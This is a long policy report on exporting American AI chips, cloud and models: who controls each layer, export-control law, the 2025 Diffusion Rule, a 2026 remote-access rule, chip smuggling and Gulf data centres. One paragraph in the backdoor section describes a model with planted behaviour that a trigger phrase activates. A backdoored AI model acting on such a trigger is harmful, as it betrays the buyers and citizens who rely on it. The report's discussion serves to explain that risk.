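# Exporting the American AI Stack: Backdoor Risks and Competition with Chinese Chips and Models

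## What the AI stack is and how a supplier can keep control of it

The AI stack is the set of layers an organisation needs to run artificial intelligence: chips and servers, data centres and cloud services, data, models, security tools, and the applications that people use. American companies supply much of it worldwide, and Chinese companies are their main competitors. Most other countries buy or rent at least part of their stack from American or Chinese suppliers. These suppliers often keep some control over the technology after the sale, and they answer to their own governments.

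The United States promotes its chips, data centres and models abroad but restricts where they may go, mainly to keep them from China. Buyers worry that the equipment contains hidden backdoors, or that the supplier will one day withdraw it. How justified these worries are depends largely on the layer of the stack.

### Who controls each layer

Suppose a health ministry wants a chatbot to answer citizens' questions about clinics and vaccinations. A local contractor builds the web page. The chatbot's replies come from a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text. The ministry rents capacity in a foreign cloud company's data centre, where the model runs on processors from Nvidia, the American company whose chips do most of the world's AI computing.

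| Layer | Who supplies it here | What the supplier can see or change | How the supplier can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and servers | Nvidia and a server maker | Normally sees nothing; can alter the chip's behaviour through updates to its firmware (built-in software) | Refuse updates, repairs and replacements; a remote shutdown would need a kill switch |
| Data centre and cloud | The cloud company | Sees network traffic and any data that the ministry has not encrypted; can reconfigure the machines | Suspend the account or cut the power |
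| Data | The ministry and its citizens | Whoever runs the storage and holds the keys can copy or alter records | Block access to the storage |
| Model | A foreign developer | If the developer hosts the model, it receives every question and can swap the model overnight | Close the account; it cannot recall a downloaded copy |
| Security tools | A software vendor | Sees much of what passes through; can change what the filters block | End the subscription |
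| Application | The local contractor | Sees questions and answers; can rewrite the model's standing instructions | Take the page offline |

The ministry's largest choice is in the model layer. It can send questions to a model on the developer's servers, or it can download an open-weight model, whose trained parameters (the numbers that store what it has learned) users can freely copy and run on computers of their choosing. The developer cannot access a downloaded copy, so the ministry no longer depends on the developer to run the model, but it still depends on whoever supplies the chips and the building that houses them.

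A supplier's power is easiest to see in the cloud. In 2021, Amazon Web Services shut down the infrastructure and accounts of NSO, an Israeli spyware vendor, after a forensic investigation by Amnesty International showed that NSO was using them to run spyware operations (Collins and Bronk, *AI Geoeconomics*, 2025). Amazon needed only control of the accounts to do this, not a secret device. A cloud supplier could shut down a health ministry's account in the same way.

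The country that hosts a data centre also has some control over it. *The AI Export Dilemma* (Winter-Levy, 2024) describes the American worry that physical access makes it easier for a host state to steal a model's parameters or training data, and that a government expecting a major breakthrough might even seize the building. Seizure is speculation, but there is a precedent for infiltration, since Saudi agents got inside Twitter in 2014 and 2015 and stole sensitive information.

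### Four risks that the word "backdoor" blurs

Strictly, a backdoor is a function deliberately hidden in a chip, its software or a model that lets someone other than the owner gain access or change its behaviour. People also use the word more loosely. Collins and Bronk, for example, write of "backdoor access" when Chinese companies rent American-linked chips in a data centre abroad, which need not involve anything hidden in the equipment.

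Hidden functions in hardware or firmware threaten the buyer because they might copy data out or act as a kill switch, which lets an outside party disable the machine remotely. (A maker could also disclose a kill switch.) The most frequently cited case in this debate is the African Union's headquarters in Addis Ababa, which Chinese firms built. As Collins and Bronk retell a report in *Le Monde*, technicians there noticed in January 2017 that the servers were unusually busy every night between midnight and two. Investigators found that they were sending data in bulk to Shanghai, and inspectors later found microphones under desks and in the walls. This is good evidence that owners can fail to notice what their own equipment sends out, but weaker evidence about chips. The account doesn't link the leak to a doctored component, and ordinary software on the servers could have produced the same traffic.

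A supplier can also add a backdoor after the sale. Simeon Gilding, formerly head of signals intelligence and offensive cyber missions at the Australian Signals Directorate, has described a thought experiment about 5G mobile networks. Professional attackers asked what they could do if they had powers like those in China's 2017 intelligence law to direct the company that supplied the equipment. They concluded that they could do a great deal and plausibly deny it, and that by then it would be too late to reverse billions of dollars of investment. They had found no actual sabotage. The same reasoning applies to any company, including an American one, that can push updates to a customer's equipment and must obey its own government.

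Hidden behaviour in a model is also the buyer's problem, but it needs a different remedy because it lies in the parameters, not in a circuit. A model might answer all of the ministry's test questions correctly and then act differently when it meets a trigger, an input such as a particular phrase that sets off planted behaviour. Running the model on the ministry's own machines keeps the developer from reading the questions, but it doesn't remove behaviour planted by the developer or by someone who tampered with the training. Political slant is a separate complaint. Jacob Helberg, Trump's pick in 2024 for the State Department's top economic post, warned of "Chinese AI built for surveillance, censorship, and intellectual property theft". Censorship is usually easy to find. If a model refuses to discuss Taiwan with anyone who asks, the ministry can discover this in an afternoon of testing.

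In a cut-off, the supplier or its government openly withdraws a chip, a service, an update or a model. The buyer suffers most of the damage, though the supplier may lose trust later. How quickly a cut-off takes effect depends on the layer. If the cloud company suspends the account, the chatbot stops the same day, but chips already in the racks keep working until they fail or become too old for the newest models.

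China's use of the equipment is mainly a risk to the United States. It can happen through diversion, in which controlled chips pass to a user or country outside the terms of their licence, or through remote access, in which the chips stay put and a customer in another country uses them, usually through a cloud service. Collins and Bronk treat remote access as the central American concern in the Gulf and Southeast Asia. They quote a local investor who told the *South China Morning Post* in April 2025 that Chinese companies were "the primary clients" of data centres in Malaysia and its neighbours. One investor's remark is weak evidence, but it suggests that the host country may be earning good money from the customers Washington wants to exclude. The host country itself risks American retaliation. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026)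 threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter licensing.

Reducing one of these risks can make another worse. If American officials could locate or disable any exported chip, they would worry less about diversion, but the health ministry would have a new reason to fear a kill switch.

### How export controls follow a chip abroad

American law lets the US government keep control of exported technology without putting any device inside it. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* explains how the system divides the work by type of goods. The State Department licenses munitions, the Treasury administers restrictions that follow from sanctions, and the Commerce Department licenses dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military applications. Advanced AI chips are dual-use. Within Commerce, the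 Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the rules, called the Export Administration Regulations. Their legal basis is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which, unlike its predecessors, has no expiry date.

A licence is the government's permission for a transaction. Whether an exporter needs one depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will use it and for what purpose. The controls continue to apply after the first sale, to re-exports and in-country transfers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance on reexports* defines a re-export as a shipment from one foreign country to another. An in-country transfer passes an item from one person to another within a single foreign country. An American item stays under the regulations "regardless of how many times it is reexported, transferred, or sold". If the ministry's cloud company sold its old servers to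 a firm across the border, it would have to check whether the sale needed a licence. The regulations also cover foreign-made goods that contain more than a set share of controlled American content or are the direct product of certain American technology or software. Covering foreign-made goods matters for AI because factories in Taiwan make most of the leading chips.

Some export restrictions apply to named organisations. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began publishing the Entity List in February 1997 to identify those who might divert goods to programmes for weapons of mass destruction, and it has since widened the grounds to any activity contrary to American national security or foreign policy. BIS can list an organisation that has not broken an export rule. The legal test, "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts", leaves some room for interpretation.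 Sellers can still deal with a listed organisation, but they need a licence to the extent that its entry specifies, and officials most often start from a presumption of refusal, according to BIS's *Entity List FAQs* (2016). Separately incorporated subsidiaries do not automatically share the parent's listing. A 2025 BIS rule would extend the controls to certain affiliates, but BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) suspends that rule until 10 January 2027.

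Other restrictions depend on the country. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sorts countries into lettered groups in its *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740*. Country Group D:5 contains those under an American arms embargo, including China, Russia and North Korea. The State Department decides which countries are on that list. China here includes Hong Kong, as the law firm Morrison Foerster points out in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), while the chip rules name Macau separately. Those rules also apply according to where a customer's headquarters and ultimate parent are, not just its address, so a Malaysian subsidiary of a Beijing company counts as Chinese.

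Most of this vocabulary was developed to describe shipments. But when a customer in Shenzhen rents a processor in Malaysia, no chip crosses a border. BIS issued its November 2026 rule to stop companies from using such arrangements to get around the limits on physical exports. The rule uses "Super Intelligence (SI)" where earlier rules used "AI" because Executive Order 14434 directed federal agencies to change the term in their non-statutory documents. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced the order on 29 September 2026. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that the order defines SI using the existing statutory definition of AI. Official names such as the American SI Exports Program therefore refer to the same technology as before.

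### Two aims and three strategies

The American government says it wants to spread its technology abroad even when it announces a restriction. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the United States as "committed to promoting the global adoption of American technology" and, in the same sentence, as determined to keep sensitive technology from being used against it. The argument for restricting access is that large amounts of computing power can train models useful for weapons development and cyber-espionage. The argument for promoting adoption draws on the experience of 5G. Collins and Bronk count the failure to compete with China in building those networks among the largest mistakes of American technology policy in 25 years. No American firm had a competitive product, and once Huawei's equipment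 was in place, few countries could afford to replace it. One estimate puts the replacement cost for Germany alone at nearly $2.5 billion.

The two aims conflict in individual sales. A new data centre abroad is another place where a Chinese company might rent computing time, and any condition that would prevent this makes the American offer slower and less attractive. A country's dependence also gives Washington influence only if Washington could plausibly withdraw the technology. A government that takes that possibility seriously has good reason to look for a second supplier or to seek AI sovereignty, the ability to run and govern its AI without a foreign party's permission.

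Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, described the dilemma in an essay in December 2024, shortly before Trump returned to office. The essay draws on dozens of interviews with officials, companies and analysts, including some in Abu Dhabi, Bangalore and Riyadh. It sorts opinion into three strategies: control, diffusion and leverage. Winter-Levy calls the groupings crude, and people can favour one strategy for chips and another for software.

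Control means sharing the most advanced technology only with a few close allies, which would exclude India, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Its advocates expect sudden leaps in what AI can do, which would make even a short lead very valuable. They also argue that if more countries compete, there will be more pressure to skimp on safety testing. The strategy works only if the excluded countries cannot turn to China instead. In 2024 Winter-Levy thought they probably could not, because China was unable to make enough advanced chips even for itself, but warned that this would not last forever. Huawei's later attempts to sell AI chips abroad made that assumption less certain.

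Supporters of diffusion want American technology in foreign markets quickly, before buyers get used to a competitor's products and find it expensive to switch. Chipmakers and investors who stand to gain from sales are prominent among them, but the case for diffusion does not rest on their interest alone. Supporters argue that AI is more like electricity than the atomic bomb, because an economy gains much more from using it widely over decades than from inventing it a few years early. Their historical example is Britain, which tried to keep its textile machinery at home during the Industrial Revolution and mainly limited its own manufacturers' market. The Congressional Research Service notes that several prominent Americans, encouraged by Alexander Hamilton, worked to evade the British bans. But a spinning machine was much easier to copy than an advanced chip, so the precedent fits models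 and know-how better than hardware.

Under a strategy of leverage, Washington would sell AI technology in exchange for political concessions negotiated with each country. Some proponents would ask only for AI-related commitments, such as protecting models from theft, reporting incidents and keeping registers of chips. Others would trade computing power for looser ties to Huawei, votes at the United Nations or military basing rights. Winter-Levy saw the Biden administration moving toward this strategy in its handling of a deal between Microsoft and G42, the leading technology company of the United Arab Emirates, and thought the approach would suit Trump too.

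But bargaining takes time. Microsoft complained repeatedly about how long its licences took, even after G42 had reportedly removed its Huawei equipment, and Emirati sources said that Beijing cited the delays as proof of American unreliability. Country-by-country limits on chips could also cause offence. One industry source feared a "trustometer" that would show every government exactly how far Washington trusted it. American officials also have to judge what the technology is worth to the buyer, because they could give away a strategic technology for minor concessions if they ask too little, or lose the buyer to China if they overrate its scarcity.

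## US rules on where AI chips may go, 2025 to 2026

In January 2025, a few weeks after Winter-Levy's essay appeared, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted the world's countries into three groups and gave most of them a quota of computing power. This was close to the "trustometer" that one industry source had feared. BIS never enforced the rule. The Trump administration abandoned it in May 2025 and took eighteen months to replace it, during which Chinese companies rented large amounts of Nvidia computing power in Southeast Asia. The replacement, in force since 19 November 2026, is based on who uses the chips rather than on national quotas, and it singles out five countries where BIS sees a high risk of diversion.

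### The AI Diffusion Rule

The rule counted chips in total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is the number of trillions of operations it can perform per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, a standard chip for training large models at the time, performs about 1,979 trillion eight-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800.

The top group contained the United States and 18 close partners, including Britain, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, whose companies could buy chips almost without limit. The bottom group contained Macau and the countries under an American arms embargo, including China, and remained largely shut out. All other countries were in the middle group, and each could import about 50,000 H100s (790 million TPP) under ordinary licences between 2025 and 2027. Small orders, up to about 1,700 H100s per buyer per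 year, did not count towards the quota.

A middle country could double its quota if its government signed a technology agreement with Washington, and a company could get a separate, larger allowance by passing a security review. American cloud companies could apply for a general authorisation to build in most of the world if they kept at least half their AI computing power in the United States and put no more than 7 percent in any one middle country. *Tougher export controls, new license exceptions aim to protect AI* describes the aim as keeping advanced AI from malicious actors while supplying those who accepted safety and security conditions. The rule also covered the parameters of the most advanced closed models, which developers do not release for download. Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, according to Hogan Lovells' *Department of Commerce expands controls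 on advanced semiconductors*.

India, which Washington wants as a counterweight to China, got the same quota as Kenya. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand were also in the middle group, while Myanmar and Cambodia were in the bottom group because of arms embargoes. No African country was in the top group. Most were in the middle, and a few under embargo, such as Sudan and Libya, were at the bottom. Most African buyers were unlikely to order anywhere near 50,000 chips by 2027, so for them the quota would mainly have meant more paperwork and lower status. The quota mattered more in India and Malaysia, where investors were planning very large data centres.

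On 13 May 2025, two days before the compliance date, BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. It said the rule would burden American companies and damage relations with the dozens of countries placed in a second tier. Morrison Foerster notes that industry and partner governments had raised the same objections. BIS formally repealed the rule only in November 2026. The repeal removes the quotas and the control on model parameters but keeps some technical parts, including the worldwide reach of the controls on foreign-made AI chips.

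### Eighteen months without a replacement

Until November 2026, American law mostly let Chinese companies rent chips that they could not import. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* traces this to a January 2009 advisory opinion, in which BIS concluded that the export regulations did not cover supplying computing capacity through the cloud. BIS reaffirmed this position in 2014.

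Dropping the Diffusion Rule also created confusion about chips that Chinese companies bought for their own sites abroad. An older licence requirement for these purchases was in the same part of the regulations, and some exporters could read the non-enforcement announcement as covering both. In guidance dated 31 May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) said that the requirement predated the Diffusion Rule and still applied. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reports that nobody knew how many chips had been shipped in the year between the announcement and the guidance. The guidance did not require data centres to switch off chips they already had.

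Meanwhile, Washington loosened limits on some direct sales to China. In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, and Trump cleared exports of Nvidia's H200, the H100's successor. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* that the Commerce Department also shelved its draft rules, including one that would have restricted sales to Malaysia and Thailand.

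Pressure for a rule grew after July 2026, when the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model that scored nearly as high on benchmarks as the latest models from Anthropic and OpenAI. A White House official accused Moonshot of obtaining banned Nvidia chips and of using the same kind remotely through an unnamed party in Thailand. Within days, BIS's enforcement arm began listing the countries with black markets in chips and those where Chinese companies rented them, even though renting was legal. Stanciuc notes doubts about whether BIS could regulate cloud services, because the agency had built its powers around the movement of physical goods. The House of Representatives passed a bill to grant BIS that authority explicitly.

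The press release from BIS, which is part of Commerce, credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, told *The Wall Street Journal* that this was unprecedented and showed that Commerce had resisted "to the bitter end", according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had also accused Commerce of standing in the way. The administration issued it as an interim final rule, which skips the usual public comment period beforehand. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) notes that agencies often reserve this procedure for emergencies. Companies can comment until 19 January 2027 but must comply in the meantime.

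### What the November 2026 rule requires

The main provision applies to data centres anywhere outside the United States. A company needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced AI chips if it knows they will go into a data centre supplying significant computing power to a company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country such as China. Under the export regulations, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, so a seller can't protect itself by not asking. The Bureau of Industry and Security expects chip exporters and data centres to investigate who directly or indirectly owns or controls their customers. It will review licence applications case by case, so it may approve some.

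"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in aggregate, or about 760 H100s at 15,800 TPP each. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained its V3 model of December 2024 on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, which have the same TPP as H100s. That is about 32 million TPP, nearly three times the threshold. A Chinese start-up can therefore still rent enough chips for experiments and modest services without triggering the rule, but not enough for a training run like DeepSeek's. Newer chips have a higher TPP each, so it takes fewer of them to reach the threshold.

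Operators cannot avoid the threshold by splitting a customer's work between buildings. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS adds together "linked data centres", meaning sites networked to share resources and balance workloads as one. The usual exemption for foreign-made goods with only a small share of American content also does not apply, so a controlled American chip remains controlled when it is built into a foreign server.

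If a data centre takes on its first large Chinese customer after its chips arrive, the owner, the operator or whoever makes the transfer needs a licence. Data centres that were already supplying such customers before 19 November have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". This phrase suggests that BIS's main leverage is over their future chip orders rather than the chips they have already installed.

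The rule gets around the 2009 opinion by placing a condition on the chips, which BIS clearly can regulate, based on what their holder does with them. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) describes the rule more broadly, as making remote access itself an export. The rule's legal basis is still open to dispute, and Morrison Foerster calls its statements about the legality of past rentals "contestable".

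BIS exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that picks the next video on a social network or the products on a shopping site, because it sees no comparable security threat in them. This matters a great deal to TikTok's owner, ByteDance, which runs recommender systems and also develops large language models. The same processors can do both jobs, so an operator relying on the exemption would need a way to know what its tenant runs on them, which tenants with trade secrets rarely want to reveal.

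A separate provision requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the data centre's customers are. BIS says these countries present a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Recipients with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements. The Commerce Secretary can add countries after consultation. The rule also restores older licence requirements for several other country groups, including the Gulf states. India, Kenya and Nigeria, which the Diffusion Rule would have put under a quota, face no such requirement for now.

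BIS justifies the rule on security grounds, citing weapons development, cyber-espionage, weaponised disinformation and the theft of algorithms. A control that stops only shipments to China does little against these threats if a lab there can train the same model on processors in Malaysia. Controlling the destination adds a check before the chips leave, when it is still easy to refuse the export. Once the chips are abroad, an American inspector may need the host government's help even to find them. Proposals to build location reporting into the chips are part of the dispute over Nvidia's H20.

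There is a reasonable argument against the rule. A rented chip stays in a building outside China, where a supplier subject to American pressure can cut off the customer, whereas a smuggled chip is beyond that control. Closing off rentals gives Chinese companies more reason to smuggle. The rule also leaves a gap. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) points out that Chinese companies can legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad.

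### A data centre in Johor

Johor, the Malaysian state across the strait from Singapore, has many data centres with Chinese customers. Suppose an operator there orders 2,000 H100s after the rule takes effect and plans to rent some of them to an AI company headquartered in Beijing to train a language model.

If the operator is Malaysian, the seller needs a licence because the chips are going to Malaysia. It would need one even if every customer were a Malaysian hospital. The Beijing company's business requires a second authorisation at 1,000 chips (15.8 million TPP) but not at 500 (7.9 million TPP).

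If the operator has an American parent, the seller can ship the chips to Johor without the first licence, as long as it reports the transaction. The American parent makes no difference to the control on Chinese customers.

| Operator's headquarters | H100s rented to the Beijing company | Licence because the chips go to Malaysia | Licence because of the Chinese customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | 500 | Yes | No |
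| Malaysia | 1,000 | Yes | Yes |
| United States | 500 | No, but the exporter must report | No |
| United States | 1,000 | No, but the exporter must report | Yes |

Small changes in the facts change which licences are required. If the operator rents the Beijing company 500 chips in Johor and another 400 at a linked site in Indonesia, the total is 14.2 million TPP and the second licence is required. If the customer uses all 1,000 chips to rank short videos, the recommender exemption applies and only the first licence is required. If the Beijing company buys the servers and rents only floor space and electricity, the older requirement for Chinese-headquartered buyers applies, with no 12-million-TPP allowance.

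The American operator's advantage is largest when no Chinese customer is involved. It can then take delivery while its Malaysian competitor waits for a decision from Washington. This makes sense for BIS because an American parent company is easier to question and punish, but a Malaysian government hoping for a domestic cloud industry has reason to disagree.

### What is known about chips reaching China

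As Parekh (2026) points out in *AI*, the US government licensed some direct chip sales to China and allowed Chinese companies to rent chips abroad, while smuggling was always illegal. Much of the public argument conflates these three kinds of business. The evidence is strongest for large-scale renting.

Parekh summarises a *Wall Street Journal* investigation in Malaysia, which found that ByteDance is the main customer for about $2.5 billion of hardware belonging to Aolani Cloud. People in the industry say ByteDance also accounts for nearly 70 percent of the business of DayOne, a data-centre developer. Alibaba was planning to use Nvidia servers at a site in Senawang. Industry leaders told the newspaper that Malaysia could become the world's second-largest data-centre hub, after Virginia, largely because of Chinese customers. These details make the local investor's remark about "primary clients",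 quoted by Collins and Bronk, more credible.

Nvidia had started to limit this business before the rule. It asked its cloud partners outside China to keep their share of Chinese customers below limits ranging from 30 to 49 percent, and to push out Chinese managers and investors. Nvidia reported $12.4 billion in revenue from China in the six months to July 2026, about 7 percent of its total. Culper Research, an investment firm that profits if Nvidia's shares fall, estimates that China drove more than 20 percent of revenue in the previous financial year, including sales to customers outside the country. Despite Culper's financial interest, its method is reasonable, because Nvidia's accounts do not list sales to a Malaysian data centre under China, even if ByteDance uses all of the centre's capacity.

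The best sign that rented computing power matters comes from the companies losing access to it. Z.AI, a Chinese start-up, has fallen behind schedule on its next flagship model, and Moonshot has warned that the gap between its major releases could grow from six months to more than a year, according to AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026), a Reuters report. Moonshot may want the rule softened, which would give it a reason to exaggerate, but it is unlikely to tell its customers and investors to expect slower releases without cause.

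Criminal cases prove that AI chips are smuggled but not how many. The US Justice Department announced in December 2025 that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. A co-founder of the server maker Super Micro has pleaded not guilty to charges in a separate case. The largest alleged scheme involves Megaspeed, which built data centres across Southeast Asia with billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and rented the capacity to Chinese technology companies. Records seen by *The Wall Street Journal* show that Megaspeed arranged to send nearly $12 billion of chips to companies in China, but not how many arrived.

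Estimates of the total vary widely. For 2024, Grunewald and Fist of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, gave a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips, with a central estimate of 140,000. Nanos and colleagues at the research company SemiAnalysis now say that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. If each chip draws 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, that is between 750,000 and a million chips.

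SemiAnalysis bases the figure partly on private sources, but it also publishes an argument from trade statistics. China reports importing 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan reports exporting to China. Most of the gap arises because Taiwan records a server's first destination, while China records where it was made. If a Taiwanese server travels to China through Malaysia, Taiwan counts it as an export to Malaysia and China counts it as an import from Taiwan. The gap therefore shows that servers reach China through other countries, which is legal if the servers themselves are.

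Nanos and colleagues divide the value of the shipments linked to Indonesia and Malaysia by the number of units to show that many of these servers contain AI chips. The average is $350,000 to $450,000 per server, far above the price of an ordinary one, and it rose sharply in 2026. On this basis they identify at least $11 billion of suspect trade in 2026. They call the public data "infallible", which is too strong. As they acknowledge, the customs category mixes AI servers with general-purpose ones. A high price also doesn't show whether a server was smuggled or licensed, and Washington began approving H200 sales to China in 2026. The statistics make it very likely that substantial traffic in AI servers passed through Southeast Asia, but they don't establish how much of it was illegal.

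They also do not show that Southeast Asia is the main route. SemiAnalysis believes that more chips reach China by re-export from the United States than from anywhere else. If so, the five-country licence covers a smaller part of the problem than its prominence suggests. Black-market prices indicate that the illegal supply is tight. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reports that a rack of Nvidia's B300 chips had reached $2.8 million by early November, while Nvidia was restricting legal rentals.

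### The objection that controls help Chinese chipmakers

Nvidia and its supporters have long argued that restrictions give the market to Huawei and its Chinese rivals, because customers who can't rely on American chips will buy Chinese ones, and those sales will fund better Chinese products. Two weeks after the November rule took effect, Reuters reported that the first part of this prediction was happening. Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance were moving part of their 2027 budgets for Nvidia chips and computing services to domestic suppliers, according to four people familiar with the matter.

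Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan (more than $4 billion) on Nvidia chips in 2027, one source said. Two sources said it might move up to half of its budget for buying and renting Nvidia chips to domestic ones, and most of the rest if it lost access completely. Huawei would remain its largest domestic supplier, and Enflame, a chipmaker that Tencent backs, would also get more money. Alibaba plans to spend more on its in-house chip unit, T-Head. ByteDance plans to spend more on its own chips and keep buying from Huawei and another Chinese designer, Cambricon. The three companies haven't settled the amounts because they are waiting to see how strictly Washington enforces the rule.

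The objection is right about where the money will go, but less convincing about what it can buy soon, because extra orders for Huawei will raise its revenue before they raise its output. The same sources said that Chinese factories cannot keep up with existing demand. The November rule worsens the shortage by narrowing the ways Chinese designers can have advanced chips made abroad. TSMC, Taiwan's largest chipmaker, has suspended some advanced orders from Chinese designers and is steering those designers towards much older manufacturing processes.

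Three sources expected AI investment by Chinese cloud companies to slow, and one expected Tencent's overall spending to fall in 2027. If Chinese chips could replace Nvidia's, total spending would stay about the same. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said of the rule, "It sets everyone back in China." Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told investors that the company might lower its long-term target of 20 gigawatts of data-centre capacity.

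The answer could change over several years. Steady orders from three of China's richest companies would give Huawei, Cambricon and Enflame a reason to expand, and many engineers would learn to use their chips. But Beijing was already pushing its companies towards domestic suppliers while Nvidia's chips were easy to rent, so some of this would have happened anyway. The disagreement is about what limits Chinese chipmakers. The rule helps them considerably if they mainly lack customers. But the reports from December suggest that they mainly lack advanced manufacturing, in which case the rule hurts Chinese AI developers more in the near term than it helps Chinese chipmakers.

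Buyers in Southeast Asia have a different complaint, because the rule affects them even when they have no Chinese customers. Nvidia has reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries on the list, and Dell and Super Micro have told customers there that they cannot deliver servers already on order. Some operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their chips, and banks have paused loans. SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion in AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI. Malaysia says that nobody will use the country to get around export controls, and Singapore's ministries say that they "do not condone" such evasion but are asking companies how the rule affects them, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Extends Advanced Computing Controls to Data Centers Worldwide* (2026).

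A Malaysian operator whose servers are stuck in a warehouse could in principle buy Huawei's Ascend chips instead, but it would be competing for them with Tencent and ByteDance, which are now placing larger orders with the same factories.

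## The Gulf data centres: the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Qatar

The US government made AI chips easier to buy in the Gulf while restricting access in Malaysia. In July 2026 BIS let the government of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and the country's leading AI company import the chips without licences. On 23 November, four days after the new restrictions on Southeast Asia took effect, the Commerce Department agreed to authorise up to 300,000 chips for Qatar. The Gulf states have money, land and energy, and can build quickly. They also have autocratic governments and close ties to China. In March 2026 Iranian attacks damaged three Amazon data centres in the region.

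### Announced, licensed and built

During Trump's visit to the UAE in May 2025, the two countries announced the UAE-US AI Campus, a 10-square-mile site in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts. G42 leads the project, and Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42. According to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, the UAE would get Nvidia chips and other advanced American technology. In return, it agreed to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in the American data centres of Stargate, a joint venture between OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank.

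The first phase, Stargate UAE, is a 1-gigawatt cluster costing $30 billion. Nagraj (2026), in *UAE–US AI Campus*, reports that by early December 2026 G42's data-centre company, Khazna, had finished two buildings for the first 200 megawatts, or 4 percent of the campus's planned capacity. The buildings are now entering commissioning, the testing that comes before normal operation, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*, and customers are not yet using them. Khazna is also about to hand over a separate 100-megawatt data centre in the emirate of Ajman.

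Governments usually count chips, while developers count megawatts. OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, provides one way to convert between them. *The Compute Coalition*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), puts the site at about 100,000 Nvidia GB200 chips and slightly more than 200 megawatts, or about 2 kilowatts per chip. At that rate, the two finished buildings in Abu Dhabi could hold about 100,000 chips, and the full campus about 2.5 million.

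The main company in Saudi Arabia is Humain, which belongs to the kingdom's Public Investment Fund. Nvidia announced in May 2025 that it would sell Humain 18,000 of its GB300 chips, with several hundred thousand to follow over five years. Humain now plans more than 6 gigawatts of data centre capacity and says it is on schedule despite the war, according to the Saudi newspaper *Al-Eqtisadiah*, in *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026). Humain wants to raise an initial $2.5 billion from investors, but the whole plan would need about $180 billion if each gigawatt costs as much as Stargate UAE, so most of it is still an ambition.

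Export licences lagged behind the announced projects. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300 chips each. That is enough for about 70 megawatts of data centre capacity, a small fraction of what either company had announced.

In July 2026 BIS stopped requiring licences for the UAE's most important buyers. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) lists them:

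- UAE government agencies, including the defence ministry and the armed forces
- G42 and its cloud company, Core42
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries

The rule puts no limit on how many chips they may import. Other buyers in the UAE, including state-owned corporations and government contractors, still need a licence unless BIS adds them to the list. BIS also intends to "favorably review" applications involving MGX, a state-backed investment firm in Abu Dhabi. The law firm Morgan Lewis, in *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026), points out that this statement is in the rule's preamble and does not itself authorise any exports.

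The approval for G42 and Core42 expires on 6 April 2027. To keep it, they must "become U.S. companies" by then or apply again, and the rule does not define the phrase. Moving G42's headquarters to Texas might be enough, even if Sheikh Tahnoun stayed in control. The approval for the Emirati armed forces has no expiry date.

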